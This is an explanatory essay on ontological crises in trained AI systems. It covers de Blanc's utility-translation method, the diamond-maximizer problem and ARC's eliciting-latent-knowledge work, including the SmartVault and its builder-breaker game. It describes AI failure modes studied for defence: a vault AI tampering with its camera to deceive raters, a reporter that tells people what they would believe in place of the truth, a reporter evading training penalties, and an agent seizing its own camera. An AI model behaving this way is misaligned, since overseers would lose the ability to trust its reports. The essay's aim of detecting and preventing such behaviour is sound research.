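# Worst-case and typical-case reasoning about ontological crises in learned AI systems

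## What is an ontological crisis, and how could a learned system have one?

An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal refers to concepts it no longer uses to describe the world. The term comes from work on artificial agents. Designers state a goal in the concepts they have at the time, but as the system keeps learning, its model of the world may no longer contain anything that clearly corresponds to the goal's terms. Today's AI systems add a further difficulty because their concepts come from training, and no designer writes them down. Researchers disagree about how demanding a solution should be. Some accept only methods that would work whatever concepts training produced, while others study the concepts that training usually produces and build on those.

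Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) gives the example of a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot has a *world model*, which it uses to predict its observations. The model's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, in this case everyday objects such as coins, sofas and people. Most of the model's variables are *latent variables*, quantities that it uses to explain observations but that the robot doesn't observe directly. For example, the robot's camera records patches of colour and brightness, and the robot has to infer from them that there is a coin under the sofa. The robot's goal is a function over the same everyday objects that gives a higher score when more coins are collected. One day a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The scoring function is written for objects with shapes and colours,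 so when it receives particles it throws an error and the robot's program crashes.

A crash is easy to notice, but the *Ontological Crisis* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, warns of changes that nobody detects until something goes wrong. A small example would be a robot whose scoring function still runs on the new model but now counts buttons as well as coins.

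### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, formalized the problem. The agent has a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns a number to every state of its old ontology $O_0$, but it needs a utility function on its new ontology $O_1$. De Blanc proposes finding a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ from new states to old ones and using the composition $U \circ \phi$, which gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. If the correspondence is uncertain, $\phi$ can return a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is then the average utility under that distribution.

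The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, $\phi$ should be nearly a one-to-one correspondence.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent moves along a corridor that it at first models as four squares in a row. It can step left or right, and its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0,0,0,1)$. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end. He allowed, as a stretch, that it might stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it had expected.

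To get an answer by calculation, de Blanc looked for the map $\phi$ and the return map $\phi^{-1}$ (not necessarily a true inverse) that let each model simulate the other as well as possible. For each action $x$, let $T^x$ be the matrix of probabilities of passing from one state to another, and let $A$ be the matrix of probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The two maps should minimise

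$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly the distribution on the right approximates the one on the left. In the opening sum, we translate a state of the five-square model into the four-square model, make the move there, translate the result back, and compare it with the five-square model's direct prediction. The terms in $A$ compare sensor readings.

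De Blanc's program searched by hill-climbing from random starting values and found several local optima. The table shows the best of ten runs alongside a rival map that counts squares from the left and treats the extra square as part of the old right end.

| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square, de Blanc's best map | 1 | 2 | 2 (prob. 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
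| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old square, counting from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

De Blanc's map makes the agent walk to the far wall. The counting map makes squares 4 and 5 equally good, so an agent coming from the left stops at square 4. Both maps are easy to defend in words, but they give the agent different goals.

De Blanc's criterion favors de Blanc's map over the counting map, but only because of the end sensors. The counting map matches the old model's fourth square, which always gives the reading "right end", to the new model's square 4, which always gives "neither". The divergence is infinite when an approximation gives probability zero to something that happens, so this one mismatch disqualifies the counting map. Without the end sensors, the counting map scores better. Calculated by hand, the movement terms alone come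 to about 5.0 for the counting map (with a suitable return map) and about 6.9 for de Blanc's. But counting from the right then scores exactly as well as counting from the left, because the two are mirror images, and counting from the right makes square 5 the only goal. An agent without end sensors would therefore have no structural reason to prefer either translation.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. In the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to search for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions were unresolved. Another asked why the Kullback–Leibler divergence should be the right measure, given that it isn't symmetric.

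Some cases would remain unsettled even with better sensors. *Ontology identification*, an article from the alignment wiki Arbital, imagines an agent that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe and whose model treats carbon atoms as basic, indivisible things. The agent then learns from nuclear physics that carbon atoms have nuclei with six protons, and that some of them, those of carbon-14, have two more neutrons than the common kind but form the same chemical bonds. A map could reasonably send carbon-14 to the old concept "carbon" or leave it out. The article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which becomes pressing once people think of minds as made of parts and notice that chimpanzees have some of them. Choosing $\phi$ can therefore amount to deciding what to value, which no amount of data about the world can settle.

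### What changes when training produces the ontology

De Blanc assumed that a programmer wrote the first ontology by hand and could read it. He also noted that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience, in which case they cannot assign utilities to its states by looking at them.

This is normal for current systems. In pretraining, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters so that the network gets better at predicting a large body of data, usually text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts, a scoring rule rates the results, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Neither procedure includes a list of concepts for the network to use. Pretraining on human text does give the network a lot of human vocabulary to predict, but RL need not. As ARC (the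 Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI alignment) points out in a recent post, the game-playing network AlphaZero had no training set, so any concepts it uses did not come from examples of human play. The rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to specify it completely.

De Blanc's agent also has its goal, $U$, as a separate component, so $\phi$ can be used to translate it. A trained network may have no such component. Its tendency to bring about certain outcomes can be spread through the same parameters that encode its picture of the world, and further training may change both together. An ontological crisis in such a network could look like ordinary generalisation, without a separate translation step. The network's concepts would shift slightly, and behaviour that used to track one thing in the world would come to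 track another.

An ontological crisis also doesn't require a revolution in physics. The Arbital article argues that a system would probably run into the problem much earlier, when it discovers a more computationally efficient way to represent diamonds and stops using the old representation, to which its goal was attached.

### Can an agent abandon its ontology at all?

An objection from early discussion on LessWrong challenges the basic premise of de Blanc's picture. Suppose designers give an agent a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis about the world, and a utility function over the same set of hypotheses. Learning moves probability from some hypotheses to others, but it never adds a hypothesis that the prior left out. When the evidence fits none of them, the agent becomes more and more confused or, if its ontology is rich enough, explains the evidence using the parts it already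 has. Either way, it keeps its ontology and its utility function still applies, so nothing needs to be translated.

*Ontology identification* describes an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises diamond and can only entertain hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. After the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what reaches its camera. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It is not obvious what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make many diamonds in our universe.

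So the objection seems right about this kind of agent, and no comfort to its designers. The agent has had no crisis, and they have not got what they asked for. (People may do something a little like this themselves. Dai observed that humans mostly keep their everyday ontology of selves, other people and dumb matter, and call on physics only in limited circumstances, without ever deciding which patterns of particles count as pain.)

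The objection is weaker for a trained network. A network's architecture fixes the range of functions that training can reach, but that range is not defined in terms of coins, atoms, or anything else a goal could mention. Gradient descent can change how the network represents coins, or stop it from representing them at all.

### Goal shift and ontology identification

The term "ontological crisis" is used for two problems. In the first, *goal shift*, a change in the AI's ontology leaves its own goal referring to something different or to nothing. In the second, people may be unable to find their own concepts inside the AI. *Ontology identification* here means the task of finding which parts of an AI's world model correspond to given human concepts, not the Arbital article of that name.

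Either problem can arise without the other. De Blanc's corridor agent faces goal shift even though people can inspect every state of both models. A program that only predicts a camera's output has no goal that could shift, but people may still be unable to get anything from it except predictions. The Arbital article points out that even if the program contains a model of the world in atomic detail, nobody has a general rule for looking inside it and counting the diamonds.

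Both cases have the same mathematical form. In ontology identification, $\phi$ maps the AI's ontology to the human one, but nobody has written out either ontology. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which is about how to train a model to report what it knows, gives an easy example. A person thinks of a diamond's location as a variable with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An AI might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. A short loop can translate between the two by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the human values covers its coordinates.

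An *ontology mismatch* is a difference between the AI's concepts and human ones that leaves no obvious translation between them. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal variables are neither more detailed versions of human concepts nor broader summaries of them. They noted in 2021 that large language models contained some structures that researchers could recognise and a good deal that they could not.

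Some human concepts may have no counterpart at all. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people care about latent variables in their own world models. They want other people to be happy, and a world in which everyone merely looks happy would not do. But a person can also care about the happiness of ghosts, and a better world model has no ghosts in it. An AI that adopts the human's model to accommodate this will predict badly. An AI that keeps its own model may have no variable to which the human goal could apply. Wentworth did expect many concepts to fare better than ghosts. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an observer with a radically different world model could notice that examining one tree tells it something about the next. (The theory of natural latents is an attempt to say exactly when this should happen.)

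Progress on ontology identification would also help with goal shift. If people could reliably find "diamond" in whatever model a system had, they could reattach the goal to it after each change of ontology, though they might have to repeat the search every time.

### The two standards

Suppose now that somebody proposes a method for finding human concepts in trained systems. Let $M$ be the set of world models that training could plausibly produce, and let $D$ be the probability distribution over the models that a particular training process does produce, as its random seed and other incidental details vary. The *worst-case standard* is

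$$\text{for every } m \in M,\ \text{the method works on } m,$$

and the *typical-case standard* is

$$\Pr_{m \sim D}(\text{the method works on } m) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for some small $\delta$. Both range over trained models. How often a single finished model meets a situation in which it goes wrong is a separate matter. As long as $D$ yields only models in $M$, a method that meets the worst-case standard meets the typical-case standard as well, and the converse fails. A model that would turn up in one training run out of a million is enough to sink a method under the worst-case standard, and it barely registers under the typical-case standard.

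Christiano and colleagues explicitly adopt the worst-case standard. If a predictor works in the way that one of their test cases describes, "regardless of how likely that is", a training strategy must not fail on it. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* explains that most techniques for avoiding serious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. Christiano instead looked for algorithms that would work however those facts turned out, and he discarded a candidate as soon as he could tell a plausible story in which it failed. The story had to be plausible because $M$ does not include every logically possible program, and Christiano dropped failure stories that turned out to contradict themselves or known facts about the world.

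The standards also require different knowledge. Researchers can apply the worst-case standard without knowing $D$, so they can work with pen and paper on systems that do not exist yet. A typical-case claim needs evidence about $D$, which has to come from examining trained models. $D$ is also specific to a training process. Changing the data, the scale or the amount of RL produces a new distribution, which may not resemble the one that researchers measured.

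## What does the worst-case standard demand?

Agent-foundations researchers and ARC have both tried to meet the worst-case standard, but they simplified the problem in different ways. *Agent foundations* seeks a mathematical account of goals, beliefs and agency before relying on particular systems. Its researchers assumed unlimited computing power and kept the set $M$ of world models as wide as they could. ARC considered only the models that gradient descent might plausibly produce, but it also required a solution to use little computing power.

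### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the best-known agent-foundations version of the problem in 2015, in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*. The task is to write a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons is carbon, however many neutrons it has, so carbon-14 counts. The program's utility is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way over the history of the universe.

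Yudkowsky deliberately chose a dull goal. The problem involves neither the complexity of human values nor the limits of computers, which people often blame for the difficulty of alignment, yet nobody knows how to write the program. An easier "unreflective" variant puts the computer outside the universe it acts on and removes any similar agents whose choices it might have to predict. Yudkowsky thought the main difficulty left was ontology identification.

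A little mathematics shows where the difficulty lies. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a standard way to score an agent $A$ that has to learn about an unknown environment:

$$\sum_{m} 2^{-\ell(m)} R_m(A)$$

Here $m$ runs over the computer programs that could be generating the agent's observations, $\ell(m)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $R_m(A)$ is the total reward that $A$ receives if $m$ is its environment. Shorter programs get more weight. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, chooses its actions to maximise expected reward under weights like these.

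To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, we would replace $R_m(A)$ with $d_m(A)$, the amount of diamond in the world that $m$ describes. The reward is part of each program's output, which has a known format, but any diamonds would be represented inside the program, and nobody has a general rule for finding them there. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme example. A program might predict a camera's output very well by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and then giving that civilisation a reason to predict the camera's output. To count the diamonds in front of the camera, $d$ would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and look there for something like our concept of diamond.

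Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could take over its own camera and show itself pictures.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to identify a goal's ontology in a given world model, and which types of world model make this possible. A solution could therefore cover a smaller $M$. One idea on Arbital is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a language that can still describe every computable environment, but in which programmers know where to look for objects and causes. A program could then search for, say, a thing made of six parts of one kind and six of another, with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed.

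The idea fails if the simplest good hypothesis in the new language simulates another program, because the diamonds are then hidden inside that program. The language must also be able to describe the real world. Soares noted that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, and wanted a set of possible environments that would contain the real one even if today's physics is wrong.

Nobody would run the resulting program. Soares and Fallenstein compared its value to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program. Soares and Fallenstein wanted this kind of understanding because they didn't trust testing alone. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator. Instead,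 it used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features of the circuit that seemed relevant.

One good objection, from a reader's comment beneath the Arbital article, is that attempts to hand-code what a word means look hopeless even for "diamond", so their failure is little evidence about alignment. Serious proposals would have the system learn what a word refers to from its experience, and it could presumably relearn the meaning the same way after its model of physics changes. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is useful for examining this objection because it starts from a system that learns the correspondence from examples.

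### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a vast number of moving parts, which can stop thieves in ways too complicated for a person to follow. A neural network, the *predictor*, takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

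The search may find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the actions get a high rating. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly unless its computation somewhere reflected the tampering. A solution to ELK would make the model report the tampering even though people cannot check.

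The obvious approach is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, an additional output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on cases easy enough that they are sure of the answers. For example, they could have a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and visible. A reporter that learns to answer correctly in easy cases may also answer correctly in hard ones.

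To see how this might go wrong, suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with rules for how the probability of each depends on others. Suppose that people do the same with a different net. Let $z$ be the values of the predictor's latent variables, and let $x$ be everything a person gets to see: the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage. Let $T(z)$ be the correct translation of $z$ into human concepts, and let $I(x)$ be what a person would infer from $x$. Two reporters could then answer a question $q$ as follows:

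$$\text{direct translator: } q(T(z)) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } q(I(x))$$

The *direct translator* maps the AI's latent variables onto human concepts. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same observations.

People supply the answers in the training data, so the answer counted as correct is $q(I(x))$. In easy cases people can see what happened, so $T(z)$ and $I(x)$ agree and both reporters get a perfect score. The reporters' answers differ only when the vault's AI tampers with the camera too cleverly for anyone to notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. No training example distinguishes the two reporters, so we don't know which one gradient descent would find.

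Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because when a person gives a wrong answer in training, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator is penalised for giving the correct one. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside because they thought that careful labelling could make errors very rare, and that any training method that really favoured the direct translator would still work despite a few.

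### A game between a builder and a breaker

ARC's researchers organised their search as a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's scenario is incoherent or that training would in fact avoid the bad reporter. If no reply works, the strategy fails and the builder has to propose another.

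Under the worst-case standard, a strategy fails if the bad reporter scores as well as the good one in even one plausible test case. ARC would have been satisfied with either a strategy that nobody could break, which would be ready for experiments, or a test case in which every strategy failed, which would make the problem look impossible.

### Can better training data help?

Training did not penalize the human simulator for imitating people who watched the footage, so the builder might take labels from somebody who knows more. A person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now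 gives a wrong answer in training.

The breaker replies with a better human simulator, one that makes the best inferences it can with human concepts. It checks all one hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters again perform equally well. Later the vault's AI finds an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through some property of transistors that nobody understands. Inference with human concepts cannot reveal the attack, so the human simulator reports that all is well.

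The next strategy is to improve human concepts. AI assistants could help people do science much faster, so that operators would understand transistors as well as the predictor does. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the assistants honest, including debate between AI systems and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard question into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that all of this works.

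They still found a counterexample, which they summarized as "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent and human reasoning from experiments and arguments are different processes, and there is no particular reason to expect them to yield the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. The gap could be large: a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, might predict how proteins fold, while a model that could also explain to people why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train. If the vault's AI knows things that the assistants lack the resources to discover, a reporter confined to the assistants' concepts will miss any tampering that exploits that knowledge.

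This counterexample works only because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to be competitive with an *unaligned benchmark*, the system that developers would train if they ignored the problem. A solution may use only a little more computation in training than the benchmark, and the finished system must run at a similar speed and do its original job about as well. Without this limit, the builder could do as much science as it takes. But someone might then deploy the benchmark instead, without an honest reporter, and ARC wanted to remove the economic incentive to do so. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expected experiments to determine the exact overhead, since overheads of 1% and a hundredfold might look much the same in theory.

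If gradient descent is so efficient, the builder can try using it to find human knowledge directly. *Imitative generalization* searches over changes $c$ that people could make to their own picture of the world. In simplified form, it looks for the change that maximises

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid c) + \log P_H(c)$$

The term on the left measures how well people could predict the data after adopting the change, and $P_H(c)$ is how plausible they found the change beforehand. If the search works, people get the best picture of the world that the available computation allows, and can use it to label the footage.

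Christiano's essay explains how this can still fail. Suppose the best predictions come from simulating atoms, and the camera's data can be read directly off the simulated atoms. A change that also explained how atoms make up diamonds and robbers would contain more claims, so people would give it a lower prior probability, and it would not predict the footage any better. The search therefore leaves the explanation out, and people get an excellent simulation of atoms without knowing where to find the diamond in it.

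This story is impossible because a computer can't simulate, atom by atom, a world that includes the computer itself. But Christiano easily repaired it. The AI would have to reason about parts of the world more roughly, and its rough concepts could still be unfamiliar to people. In the worst case, the best available world model drops the variables that people care about. This is the ontology mismatch that defeats imitative generalization, and it again raises Soares and Fallenstein's question about finding a goal's ontology in a world model.

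The situation is not obviously hopeless. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens give us the code of the simulation we live in and a way to watch it run. Working out the simulation's rules ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but once we had the code, we might match it to everyday objects in a few years and feel certain of the result. However, nobody could give a general account of how people would recognise a correct match. A training procedure needs such an account because it has to reward the right reporter rather than a convincing one.

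### Penalties on the human simulator

If no data can separate the two reporters, perhaps their inner workings can. Training could minimise

$$\text{error on the questions} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty depends on how the reporter computes its answers and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both reporters make no errors, so training would favour whichever had the smaller penalty.

The simplest choice is to penalise *complexity*. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. But the direct translator can get longer as the predictor grows, without any obvious limit, whereas the human simulator's length depends only on the human model.

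Christiano and colleagues give an exact example based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. A direct translator must specify which pattern of cells makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the penalty on complexity selects the human simulator.

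A penalty on *computation time* looks better. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out a person's whole view of the scene, while the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The breaker replies that the training questions may not need much inference. Simulating a person would then take a fixed amount of computation, and looking up an answer in a predictor with, say, $10^{13}$ variables could take more. Training on harder questions would help only if they were hard for the human simulator but still manageable for the direct translator. Working out the contents of an encrypted message, for instance, would be hard for a simulated person but would probably defeat the direct translator as well. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever set of training questions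 could overcome it.

They also tried to exploit the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes the footage last, and the human simulator needs that footage while the direct translator does not. So a penalty on using *downstream variables*, which the predictor computes late, should count against the human simulator. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hides the empty pedestal behind a painted screen, which later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip on camera.

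But a reporter can also save time by stopping early, when what people will believe is easier to compute than what is true. For example, a reporter might answer "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe that it is. A careful thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the theft may or may not happen, but people will believe the diamond is safe either way, so the reporter immediately answers that it is.

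The report then considers two less obvious penalties. The first would apply to reporters that work with too many predictors. A direct translator is like a dictionary for a particular predictor and should produce nonsense with any other, whereas a human simulator works with every predictor that outputs footage. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and answering nonsense if they don't match the original predictor's. This is easy if the predictor has a short description, and a short description can still generate an enormous network of variables, as the laws of physics do.

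The other penalty applies to odd patterns across many answers. Suppose some innocuous-looking action helps the AI tamper with the camera. When the AI takes this action, the predictor's probabilities are 49% for tampering and 1% for the vault actually protecting the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted futures. People don't know the action matters and would put both probabilities at 1%. The table shows how often each reporter would report each event.

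| | Tampering | Diamond protected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

Under the direct translator, the events are independent and occur together about 0.5% of the time (49% of 1%). The human simulator treats them as rival explanations of a diamond that looks safe and splits the cases evenly between them. If they were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time, so 0.5% is suspiciously low. A penalty on such patterns would favour the direct translator. But a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, which the reporter might get with little computation from a model only twice the size of the human one. Christiano and colleagues described their argument for this counterexample as far from conclusive.

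The counterexamples therefore differ in strength. The one against penalizing complexity is hard to escape because it needs only a large enough predictor. Those against penalizing computation time and inconsistent answers depend on shortcuts that may not exist. All of them show that a method *could* select the wrong reporter, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues ended up unsure whether ELK contained any fundamental difficulty or only a long series of technical ones.

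They also said that if somebody gave them a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They thought this might well work in practice for ontology mismatches, but expected it to break down for large models that carry out their own search or learning internally.

### Why ARC chose the worst case

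Christiano and colleagues worried mainly that a method that relies on people being able to outsmart an AI might work until AI reaches human level and fail soon afterwards. Researchers might not see clear warnings until the danger is close, and fast progress would leave them little time to find a replacement. A method that works whatever the model has learned would not need replacing.

They also thought that the stricter problem might be easier to work on. It is usually quicker to think of one way for an algorithm to fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Simple toy cases are fair game, because a worst-case method has to handle them too. And if a worst-case solution exists, aiming for it narrows the search, since most candidates fail quickly. (Whether these reasons hold up is a question for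 a later section.)

ARC's standard in practice is looser than "for every $m \in M$". The best outcome Christiano describes in *My research methodology* is convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure; he did not expect a proof of safety. He expected that making the method run would then take orders of magnitude more work than the theory. A method can survive years of attempts to break it because it is sound, or because nobody has yet imagined the model that breaks it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted more, a formal understanding of why a system should behave well.

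### The odds in 2021 and what followed

In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He based this optimism partly on an analogy with mathematics and theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. In the December 2021 report on ELK, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture of the problem. His co-authors held different views.

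ARC held a contest for new proposals in early 2022, and ELK introduced many people to theoretical alignment research. Nobody had found a worst-case solution by the end of the year, and people who looked back on the report still described the problem as open. This doesn't settle whether Christiano's 50% estimate was too high, because there may be a solution that nobody has found.

The 25% is harder to score, since ARC's picture did change. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited by one of their vaguest ideas, which was to train against the human simulator by looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator and a human simulator might both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. If the predictor represents "diamond in the room after ten minutes" and "diamond in the room after eleven minutes" with two strongly connected neurons, that connection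 explains why a direct translator's answers about them match. A human simulator's answers match because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. A training method that could distinguish these reasons might be able to reject the human simulator, but it would need a precise account of what a "reason" is. ARC has since tried to supply one in its work on heuristic explanations.

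## Which world models must a solution handle?

No method could handle every world model. For example, a predictor could be a giant table that lists the correct footage for every possible input, and it would contain nothing that a reporter could translate into "the diamond is gone". Such a table would not fit in the universe, so it is not a practical concern. But anyone who adopts the worst-case standard must still exclude some models from $M$, and the difficulty of the problem depends on which ones.

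Most of Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) deals with predictors that do inference in a probabilistic model such as a Bayes net, where the only difficulty is matching the AI's variables to human ones. They initially set aside the possibility that real networks also learn while they run, pursue goals, or contain parts that compete with one another. They did not know whether matching variables made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They still thought the simple case worth solving, because a reporter that worked on messy, realistic predictors would have no obvious reason to fail on a Bayes net.

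### Three kinds of mismatch

Even in this simple case, the AI's variables could differ from ours in several ways. For example, the AI might describe the world at a lower level, as atoms moving in empty space, while people think in terms of rigid bodies, fluids and many complicated things they don't quite understand. Christiano and colleagues found this possibility a useful source of simple examples but did not think it very likely.

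The AI might instead use higher-level abstractions that people lack. It could forecast a society's long-term future using unfamiliar laws about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. The forecasts would still have consequences for individuals, and the AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. A reporter could therefore learn to produce the words people expect without deriving them from the AI's world model.

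Christiano and colleagues most feared messy mismatches that fit neither description, where a person might not even recognise the AI's variables as abstractions. Tidy examples are hard to give, so they pointed to large language models, which might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet. But some of the models' processing might be alien, with no short explanation, and it might become harder to follow as the models became more capable than people. It would then be unclear whether a model was stating its own beliefs or only predicting what a human would say.

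### How strange can a failure story be?

In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he included his story about the atom-by-atom predictor partly to show how far he would stretch the word "plausible". In the repaired version of the story, the AI's model is still lower-level than ours or, more realistically, "just alien but simpler". He thought this could probably happen, strange as it is. Under his method, a researcher who thinks a story conflicts with an assumption about reality should state the assumption and explain why it would prevent the failure. Researchers who have run out of ideas may add an assumption that seems to make alignment possible and drop every story that violates it. Christiano was also happy to exclude weak models, such as ones that can't use natural language or roughly understand what people want.

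Many readers objected that real networks do not learn anything as neat as low-level physics or logical deduction from axioms. Christiano agreed but expected capable networks to take steps that resemble these. He also had not seen any alignment method that worked *because* a network was complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons that people can understand, but people are less likely to understand all of them.

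This seems a good answer to anyone who hopes that messiness will help. It is a weaker answer to a method that relies on a particular fact about training, such as the large amount of human text in pretraining, because the toy models may omit that fact. But under Christiano's rules, a researcher could add the fact as an explicit assumption and shrink $M$. The two standards are therefore closer than they sound, and much of the disagreement is about which facts about training are well enough established to assume.

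### Narrow ELK

Researchers can also make the problem easier by asking less of the reporter. Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to a *narrow* version of ELK, in which the reporter only has to avoid plainly wrong answers to straightforward questions. A breaker claiming that a strategy fails must show that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that the model knew it was wrong.

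Suppose the vault's AI replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. This answer is clearly wrong, because the diamond has left the building. The model understands the question if it can predict how people would use the words "diamond" and "in the room" in almost any hypothetical case. It knows the answer is wrong if it predicted the footage correctly by working out that a fake would be on the pedestal. More generally, for the model to know a fact, some feature of its computation has to track the fact reliably, and its predictions have to be good because of this tracking.

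These conditions exclude many of the philosophically difficult cases of ontological crisis. The reporter doesn't have to determine whether carbon-14 is really carbon or whether a chimpanzee is really a person. It also doesn't have to report on ghosts, because no feature of a good world model corresponds to them.

Christiano and colleagues thought that narrow answers might still be enough for safety. Under their rough plan, people with AI assistance would score possible futures by mundane facts, checking that humans were safe and still had their options open. They would leave the larger questions to future humans. This plan depends on several other unproven techniques, but it doesn't need a reporter that can settle borderline cases.

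The weak point is the word "knows", and Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of it and no general test for it. They argued that this did not matter yet, because the counterexamples to every strategy so far were clear-cut. They said it would already be a sign of progress if researchers found themselves arguing about whether a model really knew something.

### When is a translation guaranteed?

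Narrow ELK assumes that the AI's variables contain what is needed to answer the question. A general reason to doubt this is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) associates this problem of indeterminacy with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

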